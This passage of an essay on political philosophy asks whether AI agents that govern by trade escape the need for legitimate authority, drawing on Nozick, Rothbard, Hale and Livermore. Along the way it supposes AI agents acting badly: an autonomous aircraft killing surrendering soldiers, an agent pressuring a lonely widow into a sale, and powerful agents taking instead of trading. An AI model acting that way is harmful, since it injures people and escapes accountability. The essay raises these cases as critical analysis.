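In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore discusses Albania's plan to stop corruption by having an AI system choose all government suppliers, for contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be a defensible use, but he warns that governments can become too efficient. Officials argue, delay and demand reasons, and judges block orders. Their resistance protects citizens from hasty or tyrannical commands, even from leaders they elected.

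He reserves "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions in which people can still resist, and calls a system without such resistance an "algoarchy". Having isolated workers click "approve" would not prevent an algoarchy. On the river, an order to cut off a town that had voted the wrong way would once have required engineers to close the gates, and some might have refused, whereas software that always obeys would close them.

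The same friction protects officials who take bribes or obstruct good laws, so Livermore's argument supports keeping it where abuse of power is the greater danger. The argument also conflicts with part of Rost's. Rost wants a machine that accepts correction from the people in charge, but a machine that always does so is the perfectly obedient servant Livermore fears. A machine that could refuse a tyrant's orders could also refuse legitimate ones. Dividing control over the machine would ease the conflict, since no single person could then command it.

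### If agents only trade, is anyone ruled?

All these objections are to authority, so a defender of exchange can try to answer them together by arguing that an agent that only trades makes no binding decisions for anybody. It makes offers, which people can refuse, and making an offer requires no right to rule. The nearest philosophical source is Nozick. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) explains his view that people legitimately own what they acquired justly and through just transfers, however unequal the result.

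The reply works well in a competitive market. In the earlier sale, the factory's agent offers $200 for water worth $100 to the farm. Suppose another buyer offers $195. The factory's agent may have reasons that no farmer could follow, but the farmer doesn't need them to see that $200 is more than $195. The agent's cleverness doesn't make it his boss, either. If it withdraws the offer on a whim, he sells to the other buyer and is $5 worse off, which is a fair measure of its power over him. Livermore's safeguard also remains in place, because every owner can refuse an offer.

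The right to refuse a trade protects people only to the extent that their alternatives are tolerable. If the farmer had no other buyer, the same whim would cost him his whole gain of $100. A town that gets all its drinking water from one agent is in a far worse position, because refusing the agent's price would leave it without water it needs to survive.

Even when the parties to a trade have good alternatives, somebody has to set the property rules, such as who owns the seepage, and the loser can't refuse that decision the way it could refuse an offer. A machine that made the decision would need legitimacy as much as a judge does, whether or not property is itself coercive. Nozick's principle can't remove this need, because people may disagree about who justly acquired the water in the first place.

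A machine that ran the only marketplace would also have authority, even if it owned no water and gave no orders. Danaher borrows a distinction from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who holds that people's actions are guided by prices in a market, by laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and by algorithms in an algocracy. The three can overlap. If all the river's trades went through one exchange, its software would determine who could trade, even though prices determined who bought water. It could suspend the farm's account without giving an intelligible reason. It could also charge the farm $90 for a sale that brought a gain of $100, and the farm would still pay. Traders could move to a rival exchange if there were one. Otherwise, a public body might have to break up or regulate the exchange, which would give that body authority over the exchange's owner.

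Finally, trade affects people who never agreed to it. Chung and Schiff give the example of data brokers, which build profiles of people who have had no dealings with them. They argue that Nozick's test, which looks at transactions, is poorly suited to harms that arise without one. Replacing a public authority with traders may also leave outsiders with fewer ways to object. A town that loses its seepage to a private deal, for example, has no hearing to attend or official to vote out. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that privatisation arguably detaches decisions from the public, just as algorithms do.

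The same problem arises when AI delegates negotiate rules for everyone. Lechterman discusses a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give each citizen a bot, trained on that citizen's views, that would negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. This resembles Krier's bargaining, except that a law also binds people whose bots opposed it. If each bot had a veto, the result would be a genuine contract, but one citizen could block any law.

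## Moral objections to handing governance to machines

Some critics focus more on the nature of machines and what people would lose by relying on them than on who has the right to rule. Their objections can apply even to agents that only trade.

### When nobody is to blame

We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can know how it will behave. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this does not work for machines that learn. If the maker cannot predict, even in principle, what such a machine will do, it is unfair to blame the maker for the harm or make the maker pay. Matthias thought society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

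The best-known version of the argument is about war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned but acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers three parties who might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they neither wrote nor foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, like an officer who fires a shell that may miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it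 is to blame the officer. That leaves the machine, which Sparrow thinks we cannot punish unless it can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to answer for what they do.

He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame. His argument relies on the demanding premise that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing him. A similar objection to government by machines needs only the milder premise that somebody should have to answer for it if a water-sharing arrangement kills people.

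Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every decision would help only for a while. Armies will want to drop the requirement because it slows them down, and a person with the final say may still depend on information that a machine has selected. Markets would face similar pressure. The agents in the California village took about five seconds to negotiate a typical introduction, and having a person check each one would remove most of the advantage in speed.

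### Three harmless contracts

Suppose that a village gets its water from a pumping firm, which fills a tank belonging to a storage company. A full tank lasts the village four days. Over one week, the agents of several firms make three deals:

- The pumping firm's agent gets cheaper electricity by letting the power company switch off the pumps for up to three days in an emergency. It first checks that the tank holds four days' water.
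- The storage company's agent leases three-quarters of the tank to a farm. It first checks that the pumps have never stopped for more than a few hours.
- The power company's agent promises a hospital the electricity that it can now take from the pumps.

None of this breaks the firms' contracts with the village, which are fairly loose. In the next heatwave the power company switches off the pumps for three days to supply the hospital. The tank runs dry after one day, the village has no water for the next two, and an elderly man dies.

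Each agent had acted sensibly on the information it had. The case differs from Sparrow's because three careful human managers could have signed the same contracts without doing anything wrong, and the man's family would have had just as much trouble finding someone to blame. Such gaps in responsibility existed before machines, but machines could make them more common because they can sign far more contracts than managers have time to read.

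Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm caused by AI usually leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He separates being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. People are answerable if they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took every reasonable care. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. We don't blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he had been careful.

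By this test, the pumping firm and the storage company both owe the man's family an answer, because their deals helped cut off the water and both were in the business of supplying it. The council that accepted such loose contracts may owe one too. The power company is a harder case because it switched off the pumps but may have had no particular duty to protect the village's water. Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people is hard to handle in practice, and here the family might hear several honest accounts, each pointing to somebody else's contract.

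This is a good reply to much of Sparrow's argument, since he wanted grieving relatives to learn who was responsible and what their reasons were. But it gives the relatives an explanation and perhaps an apology without identifying a culprit. The reply also works only if the duty existed before the harm. Drivers clearly have a duty to look out for pedestrians, but it is much less clear that a storage company has a duty to ask about other firms' electricity contracts. If agents governed by exchange alone, the company might have no enforceable duties beyond keeping its promises and refraining from force and fraud.

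Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the gap. If there were only enough water to save one of two villages, for example, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a person from having to live with it. This argument does not excuse what happened with the tank, because nobody faced a tragic choice there and one more question between the firms might have saved the man.

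### Fining the agent

If agents held assets, courts could at least fine them. Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages but doubts this would be punishment if the machine did not suffer from it. Fines could still compensate victims if the agent had enough money, which is why Hadfield and Koh would require minimum assets or insurance.

Fines can also change behaviour. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should design them to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. An agent that responds to fines could improve in a similar way, whether or not it feels anything.

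In the village, suppose the storage company earns $10,000 a year from the lease on the tank, but the lease and the electricity deal together create a 1 per cent chance each year of an outage that would cost the village $3 million. The expected loss is $30,000 a year. An agent that had to cover this loss would refuse the lease, or at least ask the pumping firm how long the pumps might stop. But none of the agents broke a rule, so they can't be fined unless the law makes firms pay for outages regardless of fault or the village's contracts require it.

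Even then, the family might reasonably say that a transfer between accounts is not justice. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, calls punishing robots "mere staging" and warns that it would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. A firm could, for instance, give its riskiest deals to an agent with few assets and let it take the fines. Giving agents assets narrows the gap in compensation and deterrence, but it does not provide anyone to blame, and it could make matters worse if courts penalized only the agent and not its owner.

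### Can a machine make moral judgements?

Agents that make decisions affecting people's lives may need to recognise when an otherwise permissible deal would be wrong. Some philosophers think no machine can do this because nobody can write ethics down as a set of rules. Semler (2025) reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that robots therefore cannot replicate moral judgement, even in principle. Véliz agrees that ethics resists codification. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the injection makes the child cry. The programmer can keep adding exceptions, but the machine will eventually meet a case that nobody thought of.

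This objection is strongest against software that follows a list of instructions. Many current systems learn from examples instead, and Semler points out that the difficulty of programming ethics does not show that a machine could never deliberate as people do. But a system can learn the wrong lesson from its examples, and the error may stay hidden until an unusual case comes up.

Véliz's main argument is that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. To act morally, she argues, is to act for moral reasons, and nobody can appreciate those reasons without knowing what it is like to feel pleasure and pain. She compares algorithms to the "zombies" of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. A zombie will step off your foot if you tell it that it is hurting you, but because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it has really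 responded to the reason you gave.

Véliz also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This is less convincing now than in 2021, because today's AI agents often change course when given an argument. She could reply that they still only produce behaviour that fits the argument, and that nothing matters to them.

Semler, who thinks that moral agency does not require consciousness, gives the strongest answer. An agent without feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong and that pain changes how people act. If its quickest route would injure a bystander, it could notice the risk, count it as a reason to take a slower, safe route, and return to the quick one if the bystander moved away. It could also explain its choice and apply the same reasoning to a new case. Semler thinks the feelings that usually accompany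 this process in people are one way of getting it right, but that they sometimes interfere, as when self-interest makes it hard to be fair.

Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be intelligent and talk fluently about morality but seem unable to appreciate it because they lack moral emotions. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality but not act on it, in which case they would still be moral agents, though bad ones. Semler argues only that machines could be moral agents and does not claim that existing AI systems are. But this is enough to show that Véliz needs a further argument to rule out machines permanently.

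### Does a trader need a conscience?

A defender of markets might say that these objections don't matter because an agent trading in a market can leave justice to the courts. A farm's agent that sells ten megalitres of water to a factory needs to know only the price, the property rules and what its principal wants. Foresight Institute similarly argues that agents can have almost any goals if they need others' consent to get resources.

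This is plausible for a routine sale, but some of the worst things that happen in markets are legal and formally voluntary. Véliz describes how for-profit colleges in the United States have used algorithms to find customers for expensive degrees that do little for their job prospects. The software looks for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans or searched for help with post-traumatic stress. A human recruiter given that list might feel ashamed and resign, but the software would continue. As long as the customers sign willingly, neither a ban on coercion nor the incentive to make sales would stop it.

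Regulators could forbid this practice, but they would have to discover it first, and the software might then find another group of vulnerable customers that the new rule did not cover. This is the vaccination problem again, except that the agent now profits from every gap in the rules.

Parts of Krier's proposal also depend on judgement. A programmer could write a rule that lets a neighbour in labour through to the hospital for free, but the agents would also have to deal with a man having a heart attack, a child who has swallowed something and a driver who lies about an emergency.

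A market may not need every trader to make moral judgements, since it can rely on judges, regulators or a person who approves unusual deals, provided there is time to consult them. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good must make moral judgements of their own. This is more obviously true of a general assistant than of an agent that only buys water. But if agents took over more of what governments do, they would have to settle more cases that the rules did not anticipate, and relying on rules and incentives would become less adequate.

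### What a people can achieve

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that even if machines could make excellent moral judgements, we would still have a reason not to let them rule. He thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is a machine, but he objects that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement.

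For example, suppose a town argues for ten years about a dying wetland and finally votes to give up some of its own water to save it. In another town, a machine orders the same cut in water use in the first year. The second wetland recovers sooner, and the second town's residents may be just as kind and generous as the first's. But only the first town has done something admirable as a town. Unlike Sparrow's objection, this one doesn't depend on the machine doing harm. It is presumably compatible with a machine advising the voters, as long as they make the decision.

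The obvious difficulty is that letting a town decide for itself can cause harm. The wetland was dying for the ten years the town took to decide, and the same freedom lets a town make disgraceful decisions. If a majority votes to leave a poor district without clean water, the people in that district suffer so that everyone else can have the chance to show moral character. That would be hard to justify to them if a machine could reliably have prevented it.

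There is also some doubt about whose achievement it is. Estlund doubts that democracy can deliver a form of collective self-rule that avoids ruling people against their will. A resident who voted against saving the wetland and lost may not feel that she helped to save it. Donahue might answer that a football team can win a match even if one player disagreed with the tactics. A reader commenting at Forethought adds that most people already have little share in political power and can still have agency in their own lives. That is true, but Donahue's claim is about what peoples might do together, and a good private life doesn't replace that.

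Donahue objects to rule by a machine, but his argument can be extended to governance by bargaining. Suppose a town's wetland recovers because a factory closes, the price of water falls and an angling club buys the surplus water. Nobody in the town decided to save the wetland, so the town has no more reason to be proud of the recovery than if a machine had ordered it.

Other deals come much closer to a collective achievement. If 4,000 households each knowingly pledged $3 to buy $12,000 worth of water for the wetland, they would have done something together. They would arguably deserve more credit than voters, because nobody forced the unwilling to contribute. But it would be odd to congratulate the households if their delegates had made the pledges in a few seconds without their ever hearing about it. A collective achievement requires people to take up the aim themselves, and they can fail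 to do so under either system.

Delegates would also make it rarer for people to rethink what they want. Lechterman notes a fundamental objection that systems working from people's recorded preferences neglect public debate, where people test their preferences and sometimes change them. A resident who starts out wanting a green lawn may come to care about the wetland after hearing a neighbour describe it. Her agent, trained on what she wanted last year, would keep bidding for the lawn.

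### What a price can explain

People affected by a decision often want to know why it was made, even if the result is good, and many philosophers think whoever made it owes them an answer. Kiener distinguishes two kinds of answer. An eyewitness can report what caused an accident, but the person responsible has to justify their conduct by saying what they thought was good about it.

A price gives a fairly good answer of the first kind. If a village bids $200 for a megalitre of water and a factory gets it for $300, the village knows why it lost and roughly what winning would have cost. The reason is also impersonal, and doesn't imply that an official disliked the villagers or thought them less important.

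The price gives the seller a reason to sell, because $300 is more than $200, but it gives the village no reason to think that the factory should have the water. The factory may have bid more only because it is richer. The price also doesn't show whether the water was used to make medicine or to fill an ornamental lake. Pointing to the higher bid doesn't answer a villager who asks why money should decide who gets drinking water at all.

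Markets can often do without this second kind of answer. A baker who sells her last loaf does not owe the next person in the queue an explanation, because she has not made a decision about him. If bargaining replaced a water authority, defenders of bargaining could say the same about most sales of water. The authority must justify the shares because it decides how much each village gets, whereas sellers only decide what to do with their own water.

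The reply is weaker when many deals together leave a village with nothing to drink. In the case of the tank, the agents could give the dead man's family complete records of what they had checked and why they had signed. These records would probably be better than those human managers would have kept, and each would justify the contract it described. But none would give a reason for cutting off the village, because nobody had decided to do that.

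Somebody decided, or at least allowed, that a firm could lease out a village's reserve water without telling the firm that ran the pumps. People can change that rule, so the family can ask for a justification of it, even though a strict defender of markets could compare the outage to a drought, for which nobody owes an explanation. There might be a decent justification, for example that making firms report every such deal would cause more deaths than it prevented. But the family can only ask for it if a public body is responsible for the rule.

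## What a ban on coercion forbids, and who would enforce it

In the case of the tank, the firms used no force or threats, so under the working definition they did not coerce the village that ran out of water. Some lawyers and philosophers would disagree, because they think that anyone who controls what others need already has coercive power over them. A ban based on their definition would protect the village from the firms, while a ban based on the working definition would protect the firms from any force or threats by the village.

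### One spring, one seller

Suppose 200 households live in a dry valley with several springs. In a long drought, every spring fails except one, which belongs to an artificial agent. Pumping costs the agent $1 a day per household. It charges each household $40 a day, half of what a typical household earns, and people pay because the next source is too far away.

The economist Murray Rothbard, a leading defender of markets without a state, would have said that the agent coerces nobody. He defined coercion as violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or justly held property. He discusses almost the same case in *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion* (Mises Daily), a chapter from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. Friedrich Hayek had argued that the owner of an oasis coerces people if they settled there expecting water at a reasonable price and the other springs then dried up.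 Rothbard answered that the owner did not poison those springs, is not accountable for the desert, and may charge whatever people will pay or refuse to sell.

Rothbard's best argument is about the only doctor in a town during an epidemic. If refusing to treat patients counts as coercion, then patients who force the doctor to work are only defending themselves, and Rothbard thought that view would justify enslaving him. The law can't stay neutral either, because when one person refuses a trade and another draws a gun to compel it, the police must either stop the gunman or help him. This is persuasive about doctors, because forcing a man to work takes control of his body. It is much less persuasive about a spring, because an order to sell water at $2 would cost the agent's principal money but would not make anyone work under threat.

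Robert Nozick also based his political theory on individual rights, but he reached the opposite conclusion about the last spring. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) held that nobody may take an unowned thing if this leaves others worse off than when they were free to use it, unless he compensates them. He called this the Lockean proviso and thought it also limited what later owners could do. The owner of the only water hole left in a desert may therefore not charge what he likes, even if he did nothing to dry up the others. If the households could have spent $5 worth of time a day carrying water from an unowned spring, a price of $40 a day leaves them $35 a day worse off.

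The proviso may protect them less than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick never carefully specified what he was comparing people's situation with. If he meant their whole standard of living in a world without private property, that baseline would be very low, and the agent could charge well over $5 before anyone had a complaint.

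How the owner came to have the water also matters. Nozick thought the case would be different if the owner's water hole had stayed wet because he took special precautions. Similarly, a researcher who makes a life-saving drug from common chemicals may set his own terms, because he has not deprived anyone of the chemicals. An agent that built a desalination plant could presumably charge the full $40, but one that happened to hold the last natural spring could not, even though the households would be just as thirsty.

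Nozick expected the proviso almost never to apply, since anyone who buys up a scarce resource drives up the price of what remains. He noted that a buyer could avoid this by making secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. This would have been hard for a human buyer in 1974. An agent that can negotiate with every owner within the same few seconds might find it easy, so the proviso could matter more in a market of agents than Nozick expected it to in a human one.

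Half a century earlier, the legal theorist Robert Hale had attacked the idea of an economy without coercion in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He argued that when a government protects property, it forces people to leave a thing alone unless the owner consents, even if they would have used it peacefully. He remarked that although no law forbids eating in the abstract, property law forbids a penniless worker to eat any food that actually exists. The households are in the same position with water. A girl who fills a bucket at the agent's spring at night harms nobody, but the police will stop her. The agent can lift this prohibition for anyone it chooses, and the households pay $40 to have it lifted.

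Hale thought workers and customers exert pressure too. Workers get more than bare subsistence because they can withhold their labour, and customers can withhold their cash, so each person's income depends on how much pressure he can exert and resist. Hale did not think calling this coercion condemned it. He wanted people to stop treating property as the absence of coercion and to ask which kinds of pressure were justified.

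He also had an objection that applies to the working definition. If coercion means making someone act by threatening to breach a legal duty, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, including one that gives all the valley's water to a single agent. If it means threatening to breach a moral duty, we have to work out the duty before we can use the word. Rothbard could reply that he had a separate theory of who justly owns what, but then that theory determines what counts as coercion. Agents can't know what a ban on coercion forbids them to do with the spring until somebody has settled who owns it and on what terms.

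*Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski 2026) rejects both positions. Zwolinski objects that Hale's reasoning applies to bodies as well as springs, so a person who keeps both kidneys would be coercing a patient who needs one. If coercion is everywhere, the concept can't pick out the arrangements worth criticising. But the libertarian definition is too narrow. If voluntary exchange is never coercive, then coercion can't explain why competition is better than monopoly.

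Zwolinski accepts that property restricts people's options under threat of state force and that this is coercion in a descriptive sense, but he treats how much it matters as a question of degree. It matters least in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and no one holds much power. It can matter a great deal in a company town. The agent's spring meets none of these conditions, since the households have no alternative, need the water to live and face a single owner. A second spring under another owner, or a free daily ration for each household, would make the coercion matter less without any change in property law.

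A reader of Zwolinski's summary objected that he ties coercion to institutional power, when a bandit who demands your money or your life coerces you without an institution behind him. The objection is stronger for artificial agents, because an agent might guard its spring with encrypted valves and patrolling machines and never call the police. The households would still go without water, so the definition should cover the power to exclude people, whoever supplies it.

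With that amendment, Zwolinski's account handles the spring better than the other two, but it is hard to turn into a ban. A ban has to separate permitted acts from forbidden ones, so somebody would have to decide whether it starts at $5, $15 or $40. Rothbard's rule needs only a list of owners and a record of who took what. That is an advantage if agents are to follow the rule without a judge, but the rule disadvantages anyone who arrives in the valley owning nothing.

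### Risk and persuasion

An agent can also endanger people without touching or threatening them. Suppose an agent runs an old dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 300 people in the valley below. If every risk to others counted as force, the ban would also forbid driving a car. But if a risk counted only once it caused harm, the agent could keep running the dam and would owe damages only after it burst, when few of the victims would be alive to collect them.

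Nozick asked whether someone may cross another person's boundaries without consent if he fully compensates them. In legal terms, a liability rule allows this, whereas a property rule lets the holder of a right refuse at any price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nozick's reasons for thinking that crossing most boundaries should still require consent. No payment can compensate someone for being killed. If anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fixed fee, everybody would live in fear, and people whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for that fear. Negotiating beforehand is also the best way to find out what compensation is due.

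These reasons all count against the dam. Its agent could offer the 300 people money to accept the risk or move, and if they refused, it would have to repair the dam or drain it. But this only works when the people in danger are few enough to ask.

In a 2023 post on "apocalypse insurance", Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued from libertarian premises that AI developers whose systems might kill everyone should have to insure against it. Premiums would rise with the danger, so that reckless developers could not afford to continue. The premiums could be very high. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, and each life is valued at a modest $1 million, the expected loss is $800 billion. The developer would have to pay in advance, since no one would be left to make a claim.

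The argument is strong for anyone who already believes that people may not impose serious risks on others without compensating them. Its weak point is the probability estimate. A developer who put the chance at 1 in 100 million would owe only $80 million by the same arithmetic. There are no past apocalypses from which to check the estimate, so whoever sets the figure decides whether the developer can operate. Libertarians would question where that much authority came from.

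Nozick would also require a community that bans something that only might cause harm to compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If a poor farming cooperative depended on the dam, the people downstream might have to help pay for another water supply. It is less clear that a developer who lost a speculative profit would deserve compensation, and Nozick admitted he had no full theory of what counts as a disadvantage.

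Paying people afterwards can also deny them a choice over what they own. Suppose an agent can predict very accurately how much each person would mind losing something. It takes a farmer's water without asking and leaves a payment that makes him slightly better off. If his rights protect him only against a net loss, he has no complaint. Nozick wrote that letting people cross boundaries for a fee treats others as means, and he described ownership as the right to choose what happens to a thing. A ban meant to restrain highly capable agents would need to protect that right to choose, because otherwise an agent that could predict people's losses accurately could take whatever it liked and pay for it.

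Persuasion raises the reverse difficulty, since consent makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) writes that natural-rights theorists generally require consent to be clearheaded and informed. He allows that whether it was may have no definite answer in some cases.

Suppose an agent learns that a widow agrees to things when she is lonely. It telephones her every evening for a month, tells her nothing false and eventually buys her water right for half its value. Hayek thought that even a nagging spouse could coerce. Rothbard replied that the other spouse is free to leave. The widow was likewise free to hang up, so the sale is valid by his standard. Warren's condition gives her a possible case, but someone would have to listen to the calls and judge how clearly she was thinking. Her own AI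 delegate might help her more by screening the calls, as long as the buyer could not persuade it too.

### How rival guards might become a state

A ban on coercion needs an enforcer, but an enforcer that tolerates no rivals seems to break the ban. Roy Childs made this argument in a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who wanted a minimal state but also held that nobody may start the use of force. Childs asked what her state would do about a citizen who set up a competing enforcement service. If it used force to close the service, it would break her rule, and if it left the service alone, it would lose the monopoly that makes it a state.

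Nozick took the challenge more seriously and tried to show that a minimal state could grow out of a market without violating anyone's rights. His argument, transferred to the valley, goes as follows:

1. There is no state. People have rights against attack and theft, but nobody owes them protection, so they buy it. An agency called Granite signs up 120 households and its rival, Heron, signs up 70.
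2. A Granite client accuses a Heron client of stealing water, and the agencies disagree. They can fight or accept a common court. If they fight and Granite keeps winning, Heron's clients leave, because protection is worth little against someone with better protection. If they accept a common court, the two agencies act as one in any dispute. Either way, the valley has one dominant protector.
3. Ten households have joined neither agency and punish wrongs themselves. One farmer smashes the pump of anyone he suspects. Granite forbids him to use such unreliable methods on its clients, though it leaves alone any household whose methods are about as careful as its own.
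4. The farmer cannot afford a proper investigation, so the ban leaves him unable to defend his rights. Granite must compensate him, and the natural way to do so is to sell him protection at a price he can pay.
5. Granite now decides who may use force in the valley and protects nearly everyone there. It has become a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one.

The result is an unusual state with directors, shareholders and clients, but no taxes or elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once Granite has no real competitors, nothing in the market keeps its prices down or its service honest. Constitutional limits might, but Nozick did not discuss any. The households would then be no more able to refuse Granite's protection than they had been to refuse the water seller.

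Market anarchists have attacked nearly every step of Nozick's argument. In Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard treats it as a variant of the social contract in which an invisible hand replaces the agreement. He also joked that Nozick ought to campaign for anarchy, since a justified state apparently has to start from it. The philosopher Ralf Bader has since offered a better reading of Nozick. If a thief takes your car, justice requires restoring the situation that would have existed without the theft. Likewise, if a minal state would have arisen had nobody violated anyone's rights, justice requires turning existing states into minimal ones. This reading answers Rothbard's joke, but it requires Nozick to show that a minimal state would have arisen, which is much harder than showing that one could have.

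The second step may not produce a state. If Granite and Heron share a court of appeal but still compete on price and the kinds of cover they sell, the valley has an orderly market in protection, which is what the anarchists wanted.

The argument is most vulnerable at its third step. The farmer has not agreed to stop, so if he has a right to enforce his own rights, Granite violates it. Nozick lets Granite override him and pay compensation, which depends on the weaker, liability-rule view of rights. Warren argues that Nozick failed because he relied on a restricted conception of natural rights without saying so. Nozick also argued that it is wrong to punish even a guilty person on a hunch. That seems true, but there are many wrong acts that others may not stop by force.

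Nozick's solution also makes it hard for a libertarian who accepts the third step to refuse the more active governments that Nozick wanted to rule out. If Granite may override the farmer as long as it compensates him, it may presumably also tax him for a police force, provided the protection is worth more to him than the tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick could have defended a tax-funded state this way. The same reasoning would seem to allow a tax for the levee.

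Artificial agents would make one of these steps less likely and another more likely. Granite's excuse for suppressing the farmer is that the farmer's methods are unreliable, or that nobody can tell whether they are reliable. Software guards could publish their evidence and rules for each case, so Granite would have grounds to suppress fewer rivals. People are slow to change their insurers or security firms, which gives a weaker agency time to recover, but artificial delegates that compared protection contracts every hour might leave Heron the day after its first defeat.

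### Law without a state

Anarchists such as the philosopher Roderick Long also reply that states have no outside enforcer either. A constitution restrains a government only when judges, soldiers and voters have reason to act as it requires. Long thinks that if people's incentives can restrain a government, they can also restrain competing agencies. He is right that nothing outside a legal system guarantees that it will work. But it doesn't follow that every set of incentives works equally well, and a constitution at least establishes in advance which court makes the final decision.

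David Friedman, whose *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) was an early case for market anarchism, later made medieval Iceland its standard example. From about 930 Iceland had a common law code and courts but no executive to enforce their verdicts. A man who won his case had to collect the damages himself, and if he was too weak, he could transfer the claim to somebody stronger. The system lasted for more than three hundred years. In its last decades a handful of families gathered most of the chieftaincies and fought one another, and from 1262 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. The first two centuries support Friedman. The ending closely resembles Nozick's second step, although it was bloodier and the state that took over was foreign.

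Merchants have done better than whole societies at policing themselves. The economist Avner Greif argued that Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean kept their overseas partners honest because anyone who cheated one member of the group lost the business of them all. Others, notably Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, dispute this and point to evidence that the traders also went to court. Even on Greif's account, the arrangement governed only people who wanted to keep trading with one another, and gave no remedy to outsiders whom a trader harmed, such as someone run down by his ship in the harbour.

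Boycotts are also the main private remedy against an agency that turns to robbery. In the early chapters of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick doubted that they would work unless very little could be kept secret, since some clients would quietly pay for the extra protection that a ruthless agency offers. He conceded to the anarchists that an open plunderer gets no willing help from its victims, whereas many people obey a state and fight for it because they think they ought to. The lack of willing help would be less of a handicap to an agency whose guards were machines.

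### What software can enforce

Artificial agents are appealing here largely because software might enforce parts of the ban without police. Encapsulation already stops one program from reading another's data. The table applies this idea to the valley.

| Task | What software can do by itself | What still needs guards or a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop agents taking one another's money or data | Refuse any transfer that the owner has not authorised | Guarding the computers |
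| Make buyers and sellers keep their promises | Hold the payment until a meter records the delivery | Deciding what is owed if the meter is wrong or the water is foul |
| Stop people stealing water | Lock the valves and report any unexplained flow | Catching someone who cuts the pipe |
| Prevent fraud and pressure | Flag odd terms and impose a waiting period | Deciding what a seller understood when she signed |
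| Limit dangerous activities | Keep a gate shut until its operator shows proof of insurance | Estimating the danger, and stopping operators who ignore the system |
| Protect ownership | Keep a register that nobody can secretly alter | Deciding who owned the spring to begin with |

Software enforces a ban on coercion best when the thing at stake is digital and can be taken only through a transfer that the system can refuse. In other cases, enforcement depends on a fact that somebody has to establish. Hale gives a good example of how hard that can be. A driver tells a pedestrian that for a thousand dollars he will take enough care to avoid hitting him, and that otherwise he will do nothing to avoid it. Most people would call this a threat because the driver already has a duty to take care, even though he is offering to act and "threatens" only to do nothing.

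Suppose the agent that runs the valley's floodgates asks for $10,000 to close them as a storm approaches. If the agent had already promised to close them, the demand is extortion, but if it had promised nothing, the $10,000 may be the ordinary price of a service. A program can search the contract for a promise about storms. But if the contract says only that the agent will operate the gates with reasonable care, the parties need a judge to decide before the storm arrives whether that includes closing them.

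Automatic enforcement can also be too rigid. Like the software that worries Livermore, a locked valve would make no exception for a sick child. Nozick's proviso would require some exceptions as a matter of right, because it limits the agent's power to set its price once the other springs have failed. The valve would therefore need an override controlled by somebody outside the bargain.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* proposes a rough test for whether a body is a state, which is whether it announces that it will do its best to punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. A body that guarded the valley's computers, controlled the override and had the final say in disputes would only have to make that announcement to pass. Long would presumably want to divide these jobs among competing firms. The households would then need to know what happens when one firm's court orders the valve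 open and another's orders it shut.

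## Whether powerful agents would trade when they could take

If nobody can make an agent obey a ban on coercion, it will trade rather than take only when trading serves it better. Several writers argue that trade, or at least restraint, would often serve an agent better, even one that cared nothing about people. They mostly ask whether people would be safe among such agents, which is a narrower question than whether trade could govern the agents.

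### Something to lose

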